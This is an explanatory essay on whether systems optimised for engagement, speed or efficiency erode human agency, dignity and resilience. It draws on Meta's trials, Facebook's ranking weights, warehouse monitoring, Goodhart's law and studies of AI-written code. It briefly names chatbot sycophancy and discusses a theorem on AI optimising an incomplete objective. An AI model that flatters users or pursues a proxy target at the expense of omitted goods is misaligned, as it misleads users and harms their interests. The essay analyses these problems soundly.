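# Do systems optimised for engagement, speed or efficiency erode human agency, dignity and social resilience?

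## The claim and the terms it uses

The makers of social media feeds, chatbots, warehouse software and automated public services usually pick a quantity they can measure and build the system to raise it. The quantity may be time spent on a feed, units handled per hour in a warehouse, or the share of cases a fraud detector gets right. Critics argue that raising such a number does not by itself improve anyone's life. Some go further and argue that pursuing it weakens people's capacity to run their own lives, the respect they receive from institutions, and a society's ability to cope with shocks.

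Instagram and TikTok give the critics a concrete case. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Instagram's owner Meta, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether the company had designed Instagram to be addictive. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026), CNN's account of the hearing, describes an internal document in which the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, wrote that short videos had "driven time to all-time highs". A 2022 planning document projected that average time spent would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these figures were goals, and said that the company had moved on from time targets to "utility and value".

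Users may value an app while others are on it, yet prefer that everyone, themselves included, stopped using it. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. For this, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay. On average, students would have paid $24 for the collective deactivation of TikTok and $6 for that of Instagram.

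Economists usually infer what people want from what they do, and call this revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The students' answers fall between the two, because the researchers promised to carry out one randomly drawn student's choice if enough of the university signed up.

The two results are consistent. Let $u(1,X)$ be what a student gets from using the app when a fraction $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ what she gets from staying off it. Count life in a world without the app as zero. If the app is free, she uses it whenever $u(1,X) > u(0,X)$, and the standard measure of her benefit is the difference between the two. But her benefit from the app's existence is $u(1,X)$. Suppose that using it is worth −2 to her and staying off it is worth −5. The standard measure is then +3 and she uses the app, but she would be better off if nobody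 had built it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can happen without any weakness of will, as long as being left out makes people worse off. Fear of missing out was the most common reason the students gave for staying on the app.

Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. Those who refused seem to like the product more. Among the Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The study's averages therefore do not apply to users in general, but it is much harder to dismiss the existence of many trapped users.

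### How a system uses its target

An optimisation target is the measured quantity that designers or managers set a system to increase. Very often it is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. Feeds mostly use engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Workplaces mostly use throughput, the number of units, cases or tasks that people or machines complete in a given time. Chatbot developers may use the user's approval, and the best-known failure with this target is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

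Engagement-based ranking orders content by how likely each user is, according to a prediction, to engage with it. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published notes and code for its "For You" feed that set out the procedure. The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everywhere else, and drops duplicates, old posts and muted accounts. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, and so on through fifteen actions. The score is a weighted sum,

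$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

and after some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the highest scores go to the top. The predictions rest mainly on past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* boils the method down to one question that most large platforms try to answer: how did similar users engage with similar posts?

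To illustrate the effect with invented weights, suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. A post with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The post that starts arguments ranks higher, even though four times as many people would like the other one. X does subtract points for blocks, mutes and reports, but if a reader regrets the last hour and presses nothing, the posts they saw lose no points.

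Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate work. In Amazon's French warehouses, workers use hand-held scanners that record each completed task. The company turns these records into indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring*, a case summary from the European Data Protection Board. Supervisors can see how many items a worker scanned in the last hour and any interruptions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. They then coach the worker or move her to another task. Amazon says in its statement on the case that its systems also shift work between teams when orders peak.

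Two of the indicators listed in *Employee monitoring*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, have opposite effects on pace. One flags ten minutes or more without a scan, and the other flags an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. The second discourages speed, so not all of the monitoring pushed workers to go faster. The regulator judged both indicators illegal and fined the company €32 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that France's Council of State later cut the fine and held that some of the real-time tracking was lawful.

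### Agency, dignity, resilience and flourishing

Agency is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and values and to act on them effectively. A tenant exercises agency when she reads up on her rights, concludes that her landlord owes her a repair and gets the repair done. A man lacks agency when he opens an app to answer one message and looks up fifty minutes later, having wanted none of what he watched, even though he was tapping and swiping throughout and an engagement log would show a busy user.

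Dignity is a person's standing as someone who is owed respect and reasons, and who is not merely a means to an output. An official who turns down a benefit claim can respect the claimant's dignity by explaining why and listening to her answer. Her dignity is not respected if an office freezes her payments because of a risk score that nobody will explain. Respecting people's dignity is different from satisfying them. A claimant who is given reasons and heard may still be furious, and a patient may be content even though her doctors decide everything without consulting her.

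The philosopher Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, understands dignity as a value inherent in every human being. If that is right, no system can take dignity away, but the treatment it calls for can erode. The claim that these systems erode dignity therefore has to be about how institutions treat people.

Resilience is the capacity of a system to keep its essential functions through a shock and to recover afterwards. A hospital is resilient to a network failure if its staff can switch to paper and go on treating patients. A factory that keeps only half a day's parts from a single supplier is not resilient, because one late ship stops the line, even though the factory may have run for years without interruption. Such a factory is stable, meaning that it runs steadily while conditions stay normal, but it is also brittle, meaning that it performs well in expected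 conditions and fails severely in unexpected ones. A society's resilience also depends on whether people will cooperate in an emergency, which is one reason critics of social media watch affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Flourishing is the broadest of these terms. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) defines it as the extent to which every part of a person's life goes well, including the communities and surroundings she lives in. The paper breaks it down into happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Nobody attains the ideal completely, so a person can flourish in some respects and not in others, as when someone is rich and cheerful but has no one to call in a crisis.

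### The argument in five premises

The case against optimising for engagement, speed or efficiency runs as follows:

1. The system raises its target.
2. The target omits part of what matters.
3. Strong optimisation makes the omitted part lose ground.
4. Agency, dignity and resilience are among the omitted parts.
5. Users, markets and managers do not reliably correct the loss.

The first premise is the least controversial, though the systems are less precise than their reputation suggests. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The predictions are useful in aggregate. Jonathan Stray, whose group reviewed the evidence on ranking, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement does keep users coming back over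 the long term.

Engineers have acted as if the second premise were true. In 2018 Facebook adopted a ranking score called "meaningful social interactions", which multiplied predicted engagement by a measure of how close the user was to the person posting. The multiplier should have been unnecessary, because a model trained on engagement could learn whether a given user prefers friends to brands. The Knight First Amendment Institute interprets the multiplier as an attempt to protect long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure.

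The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Optimising for a target can leave an omitted good unharmed, or even promote it. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, students still placed a large positive value on the apps when asked whether everybody should give them up. A maps company doesn't need to measure drivers' contentment if getting them there quickly produces it. The premise holds only if the omitted good competes with the target for something scarce, such as attention or staff time, or if the target is easier to raise in a way that damages the good. The usual reason for expecting such a way to exist is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The fourth premise then has to be shown separately for agency, dignity and resilience, because evidence about one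 of them is only weak evidence about the others.

One objection to the fifth is that people leave products that are bad for them. Zuckerberg made this argument in court, asking why anyone would keep using something that gave them a bad experience, according to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Stray, who does not speak for the platforms, thinks there is a pretty good argument that someone who returns to a product over months or years is getting something out of it. The product market trap is a counterexample, because trapped users keep returning to a product they would rather did not exist. How common such cases are is an empirical question. The Twitter audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* is one attempt to compare rankings by engagement with rankings by what users say they want.

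Tools for self-control have not obviously closed the gap. Instagram introduced a "Take a Break" feature in 2021, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*, reports that documents in a later trial put its use at 1.8% of teenagers. Mosseri, Instagram's head, told the court that uptake was lower than he had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The figure is ambiguous because teenagers may have been unable to stop, unaware of the feature, or happy with their use of Instagram.

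Markets could correct the loss if a better product drew users away. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) reports that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. Bursztyn and colleagues add that if people stay with a product to avoid being left out, a firm could profit by making it worse to be left out. They cite as an example the green bubbles that mark Android users' messages on an iPhone.

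Managers sometimes step in. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* reports that a Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and pushed those posts down the feed. Users saw fewer of them, but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker version, and the company approved it after it left more of these posts in view but didn't reduce visits.

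### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that raising the measure a system is optimised for does not automatically serve people. It requires only the first two premises and some real cases in which that measure rose but something people care about did not. The TikTok experiment nearly establishes the claim for engagement, at least among the students who took part. Defenders of engagement metrics can readily accept it, since few people would insist that more minutes of use always mean a better life.

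The strong claim is that pursuing the target leaves agency, dignity or resilience lower than it would otherwise have been. This claim needs all five premises and a different kind of evidence. Researchers have to measure agency or resilience directly instead of inferring its decline from heavy use. They also have to compare the product with the same product under a different target, preferably with users or workplaces assigned at random. The comparison should run long enough for people to adapt, because a loss they repair within a month is not much of an erosion.

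The TikTok study does not meet this standard because it compares a world with TikTok to a world without it, so it cannot separate the effect of engagement-based ranking from the effect of short videos or of having one's friends on an app. It also measures what students would pay, not their capacity to think and act for themselves. The strong claim can also be true of one system and false of another. Proof that a particular warehouse target degrades the people who work under it would not show whether hospital scheduling software does the same.

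### Preferences, flourishing and the value of efficiency

Clicks are a poor guide to what people want, but Tasioulas thinks better measurement would not solve the whole problem. He rejects the view that the right thing to do is whatever maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. He attributes this view to the AI scientist Stuart Russell and suspects it is close to a default among leading figures in the field. He objects that preferences can rest on prejudice or false information, and that people under oppression adapt theirs to what they can get. Adding preferences together can also override rights. For example, if enough Roman spectators wanted to watch lions kill Christians, their preferences would outweigh those of the Christians. In economic policy, governments and firms use wealth as a proxy for the satisfaction of preferences, which is itself a proxy.

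His alternative, which he calls humanistic ethics, has three parts. The first is that there are many values and they are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every option. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even though no single career is best for her. The second is that procedures matter as well as outcomes. Most of us would take the most accurate cancer diagnosis whoever or whatever produced it, but a prison sentence from a robot judge would lack the reciprocity between citizens that the rule of law involves, even if the robot were less biased than a human judge. The third is that living well means taking part, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would not have given its citizens good lives.

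Incommensurability matters most for the second premise. If Tasioulas is right about it, no refinement of the target will capture everything that matters, because there may be no single function to write down. For example, a bail system built to predict who will abscond or reoffend takes no account of what detention does to the defendant's children, however accurate it becomes. This does not establish the strong claim, because a court could use the prediction as one consideration among several, and a firm could raise its chosen metric within limits that protect other values. The objection from the lions is also weaker against a feed that ranks posts for one person, since no one's preferences are outweighed by other people's. Tasioulas calls the objections fatal, but concedes that some philosophers defend revised versions of the theory that try to meet them.

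VanderWeele and Teubner start from the good life rather than from preference. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele proposes asking how any AI product will affect each of the six domains, and considering a redesign where the answer is bad. They judge that robotic surgery and help with train timetables do good or at least no harm, that practice tools for autistic children help up to a point, and that companion chatbots probably damage relationships in the long run, so developers should stop making them. Their central argument is that the benefits of AI are mostly instrumental, while many of the threats are to things that are good in themselves, such as reasoning and friendship.

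The paper is a review with no new data. Its most drastic recommendation needs evidence on how companion chatbots affect loneliness in the long term, and its authors call for trials to provide it. They also declare commercial interests: VanderWeele has received consulting fees from the company Gloo, and Teubner is a co-founder and shareholder of Filter Labs. A more basic problem is that they measure flourishing with a twelve-question survey. A company that trained its chatbot to raise users' survey scores would still be optimising for a proxy, although a better one than minutes of use.

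Defenders of efficiency can reply that much of what people value takes money and time, and efficient systems supply both. A faster route, for example, gives a parent twenty more minutes with her children. VanderWeele and Teubner include health in their list of things worth having for their own sake, so a surgical robot that saves a life provides something valuable in itself. Tasioulas also wants education, justice and health care to become more efficient. This reply is a strong objection to the view that optimisation is harmful as such, but it is weaker where the gains and losses fall on different people. A customer whose parcel arrives a day early is better off, but the worker whose scanner logged her ten-minute pause is compensated only if some of the gain reaches her through higher wages, shorter hours or an easier pace.

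## How a measured target comes apart from its purpose

The main support for the third premise is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

That wording leaves open whether the goal itself is harmed or the measure only becomes less informative. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise the four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished behind the law.

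In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get better players than by picking at random, but not the best ones. In extremal Goodhart, a correlation that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it. Amateur runners who cover more miles a week tend to be faster, but a runner who triples her mileage will probably injure herself. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal move together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Holding a thermometer under the cold tap lowers the reading but doesn't reduce the patient's fever.

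Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

### What selection does to a noisy score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an editor scores 1,000 articles, and each score is the article's true value plus an error:

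$$S = V + E$$

Let $V$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables, so that the average article has a value of 0. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the top score is about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Because value and error have the same spread, each contributes half of a score on average, so $\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = s/2$. The winning article's value is therefore only about 2.3 on average.

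The editor has still done well, since an article picked at random would be worth 0 on average, while the top scorer from a million would be worth about 3.4. If she takes the winning score at face value, she will be disappointed. This is called the optimizer's curse, and she can correct for it by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat for this sort of reason. In this example, though, halving the scores corrects only her expectations and not her choice, because the same article still comes top.

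The gain can vanish if the errors have much heavier tails than the values, so that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal curve. Suppose the values are as before, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x$ for every $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 articles, the largest error is now typically more than 1,000 and usually hundreds ahead of the next, while nearly all the values lie between −3 and 3. The top article is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Because errors are independent of values, that article's expected value is close to 0, about what the editor would get by choosing at random.

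El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The editor's selection is useless because its errors are heavy-tailed, and it would become harmful if whatever inflated an article's score also lowered its value, as a misleading headline does.

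Very heavy tails occur in practice. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reports that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that the feed's ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Those posts are unlikely to have been worth millions of times as much to their readers.

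### A theorem about what the target leaves out

The editor's target was a noisy measure of everything she cared about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a target that omits some of what a person cares about. In their model, she cares about $L$ attributes of the world's state $s$, and more of any attribute raises her utility $U(s)$. Because resources are scarce, the state must satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, and more of any attribute raises $C(s)$. She cannot act herself, so she gives a machine a target that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The machine then raises the target as far as the constraint allows.

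Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose revenue and interaction quality start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The designers include only revenue and interaction quality in the target. If the machine raises these two evenly by lowering the other two, utility climbs to 20, when all four reach 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and interaction quality are about 7.1 each, variety and well-being are 0, and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

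The loss in this example is modest. The theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any level $u$ one cares to name. One condition is that the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as $u$,

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\},$$

is compact for every $u$. Loosely, if anyone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because each further unit of one good does less for the person while costing as much of the others. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Given both, every continuous target that rises with its $J$ attributes eventually pushes utility below $u$, whatever algorithm the machine uses.

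Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some arrangements avoid the loss. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitably built target rises only when utility does. This is difficult because designers would have to protect attributes they never listed.

Alternatively, the person can revise the target or switch the machine off at regular intervals. If the machine may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, and she always builds the target from the $J$ attributes on which a little extra resource does the most good, utility rises as long as the machine moves slowly compared with her revisions. Combining regular revision with protection of the attributes left out of the target achieves the best feasible state.

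Feeds and workplaces plainly meet some of the theorem's conditions. Attention and staff time are scarce, no target covers everything, and most goods have diminishing returns. It is less clear that the omitted goods can fall without limit, since users eventually leave a feed that makes them miserable. The theorem also concerns a fixed target that a machine pursues as far as it can, whereas companies revise their targets and often stop well before that point. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect harm from a target that nobody revises, but it can't be used to predict when the harm will start, and in the example above optimisation did good at first.

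Revising the target is a less reliable remedy outside the model, because the person who revises it may not be the person who bears the loss. For example, a company that revises its feed to protect revenue may leave its users no better off. Economists study a related problem, the principal-agent problem, in which someone designs incentives for another person whose actions she cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that this is closely related to the problem of specifying a machine's objective.

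### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook revised its target. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported a second motive based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

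To design the new measure, the company's staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's account of the documents for CNN. The staff settled on 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. They multiplied these points by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An angry face counted as much as a heart. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions counted more than likes because the company reasoned that they showed a greater emotional impression.

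The change worked by the company's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, the number of daily users mostly improved, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had dropped. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were crowding out the rest of its content. He had a commercial interest because BuzzFeed stood to lose traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint, and a memo that November reported that posts with more negative comments drew more clicks.

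Political parties changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms fit this well. The first is causal Goodhart, since comments are a sign of friendship when friends write them, but provoking strangers into commenting does not make them friends. The second is adversarial Goodhart, since publishers and parties then learned what the formula rewarded. Asking users which interactions they valued could not prevent either problem, because their answers described how people behaved before anyone had a reason to chase the points.

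The parties' figures are their own estimates, and Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Facebook's changes to the angry-face reaction provide better evidence. It cut the weight of all reactions from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, then reduced anger's weight to zero that September. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists found users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change.

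Facebook changed other weights in the same round, so the weight on anger may not have caused all the harm. Still, the old formula had been making the feed worse than it needed to be, as expected from the third premise. The result is also evidence against the idea that engagement and quality must always conflict, since Facebook improved the feed's quality without losing engagement.

### Code written and software used

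A more recent test comes from software companies, where AI tools have made code much faster to write. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

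Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. In their main estimate, He and colleagues put AI's effect on a given developer lower, at 1.46 times, because the raw figure includes everything else that changed at the company. Two other methods put the average increase from adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

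The developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output rose mainly as each developer adopted the tools and kept using them, and it changed little at the date of the mandate. This is evidence against gaming, but it does not show that the extra code was useful.

Human review suffered, but the count of merged pull requests did not show it. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

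Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, found that 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without explicit review.

It is uncertain whether the loss of review did damage. At the company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both are short-term measures that can miss security holes and code that nobody understands. The target omitted human scrutiny, which then declined, but nobody has yet shown that the software got worse. The case therefore supports the second premise better than the third.

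In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code developers produce with AI tools reaches users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, with similarly active developers one year earlier. Adopting successive generations of AI tools raised commits (saved batches of changes) by a cumulative 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users install) rose by 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but their total usage in the first three months after launch did not increase in any marketplace.

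Some of the rise in commits may come from busy periods, when people tend to adopt new tools of any kind. Commits also rose among developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, but that lasting rise of 23% is far too small to account for the whole effect.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks: people still have to review and launch what the machines write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity, giving a firm unlimited amounts of an input that makes up a share $s$ of its costs multiplies output by at most

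$$(1-s)^{-1/3}.$$

If writing code made up half the cost, reducing the time it takes to zero would raise output by only about 26%. A manager who tracked commits would conclude that her developers had become nearly three times as productive. But releases also rose, so pursuing the target had not undermined its purpose. The flat usage figures are harder to interpret, because the new apps may be poor or users may need more time to find them.

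### When people adopt the metric as their own

In these cases the metric changed what people did. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a metric can also change what they want, which he calls value capture. A person whose values are rich, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, a man buys a step counter to improve his health and ends up pacing the kitchen at midnight on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps. The number appeals to him partly because he can see from it at once whether he has succeeded and how he compares with his friends, but the people who chose it did not take his knee into account.

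Value capture differs from giving in to incentives. An editor whose values had been captured by a metric would sincerely believe that the post with the most comments was the best post. The Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried not to attack their opponents but ultimately used what worked, and BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make content they considered bad. Both groups resented the metric, so their values had not been captured.

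If value capture is common, it matters a great deal for the fourth premise, because agency includes the capacity to form one's own values. It would also be hard to detect, because it changes what people want and so closes the gap that surveys would otherwise reveal between what they do and what they say they want. Nguyen's philosophical analysis and recognisable examples make it plausible that value capture occurs but do not establish how common it is.

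### When guardrail metrics work

Large organisations have to measure something, because nobody can read 196,000 pull requests or billions of posts, and decisions made without figures leave room for favouritism. Their usual defence against Goodhart's law is a guardrail metric, a second measure that a change must not worsen, however much it improves the target metric. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, guardrails hold some of the omitted attributes fixed, but they can protect only what the organisation has thought of and can measure.

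A guardrail must also be able to block a launch. At Facebook, engagement was in effect the guardrail, and an attempt to reduce false content had to stay within it. In 2020 staff wanted to stop boosting posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change for those subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but an internal memo about his response, which Hagey and Horwitz obtained, added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the company's measure of engagement.

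Safeguards also have to work in extreme cases. Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their scores, for instance by half. This worked on a post with a few hundred points, but a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top of the feed.

People can also satisfy a guardrail without serving its purpose. For example, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of code review alongside output. A coverage target alone would be easy to meet, because reviewers at the company they studied were already approving about half of pull requests without commenting. Requiring a comment would help only until reviewers learned to type "ok". Facebook had that problem with its ranking formula. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push content up the feed.

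## Whether engagement shows what people want

Facebook's formula failed partly because publishers and parties learned to exploit it. Even if nobody had, engagement could still be a poor guide to what people want, because people don't always do what they want to do. Defenders of engagement as a target think this matters little. They argue that a user who watches a video to the end has given up time for it, which is some evidence that she values it, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort. A platform can also observe thousands of small choices for every survey question a user would be willing to answer. And some people are wrong about what they want, such as a subscriber who says he wants more foreign news but never opens any.

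### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe how this defence can fail even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she is hoping he will put it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, he might have been right to refill it.

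In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a user as she scrolls through a stream of items. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of her. With probability $p$, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, and they assume that its view of her welfare is the correct one.

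While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to the reflective self on average, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that her interest lasts. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Her session therefore has two phases. She first sees an average of $1/(1-q)$ items while she is interested, and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self carries her through another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of those costs her $W$. Adding the phases gives her expected session length $T$ and her expected welfare $S$:

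$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, she never opens the app and both quantities are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content. The table shows the results for a user with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
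| Original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish feed | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Most moreish feed she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the more moreish feed from the more interesting one, because the user views eight items on each. Her welfare falls from 5 to 2 with the moreish feed but rises to 8 with the interesting one. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, her welfare reaches zero when sessions reach ten items. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, so the platform would see sessions lengthen steadily until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, if only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

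This also means that continued use doesn't show how much someone benefits. Jonathan Stray argues that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. That is correct in this model, but the benefit can be tiny, since a user with a welfare of 0.1 keeps opening the app just as one with a welfare of 8 does. Users may return without even that small benefit if an app's popularity has made life without it worse, as in the product market trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users.

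Moreishness can sometimes increase welfare. Suppose moreish items are also somewhat more valuable, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$, with everything else as in the original feed. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The user gives up shortly before $p$ reaches 0.9. A platform that started with a dull feed would therefore be right to follow engagement for a while, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine was beneficial at first and harmful later.

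The model is not based on data, and it assumes that the reflective self knows best. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit, so they are better at avoiding bad products than many real people are. The platform in the model is also unusually benevolent. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) points out that most platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, so the three extra items in the moreish feed would bring in money whether or not the user was glad of them.

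### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based timeline than with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest tweets first. If time spent shows preference, users preferred the engagement-based timeline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues, tested whether users also said they preferred it when asked about individual tweets.

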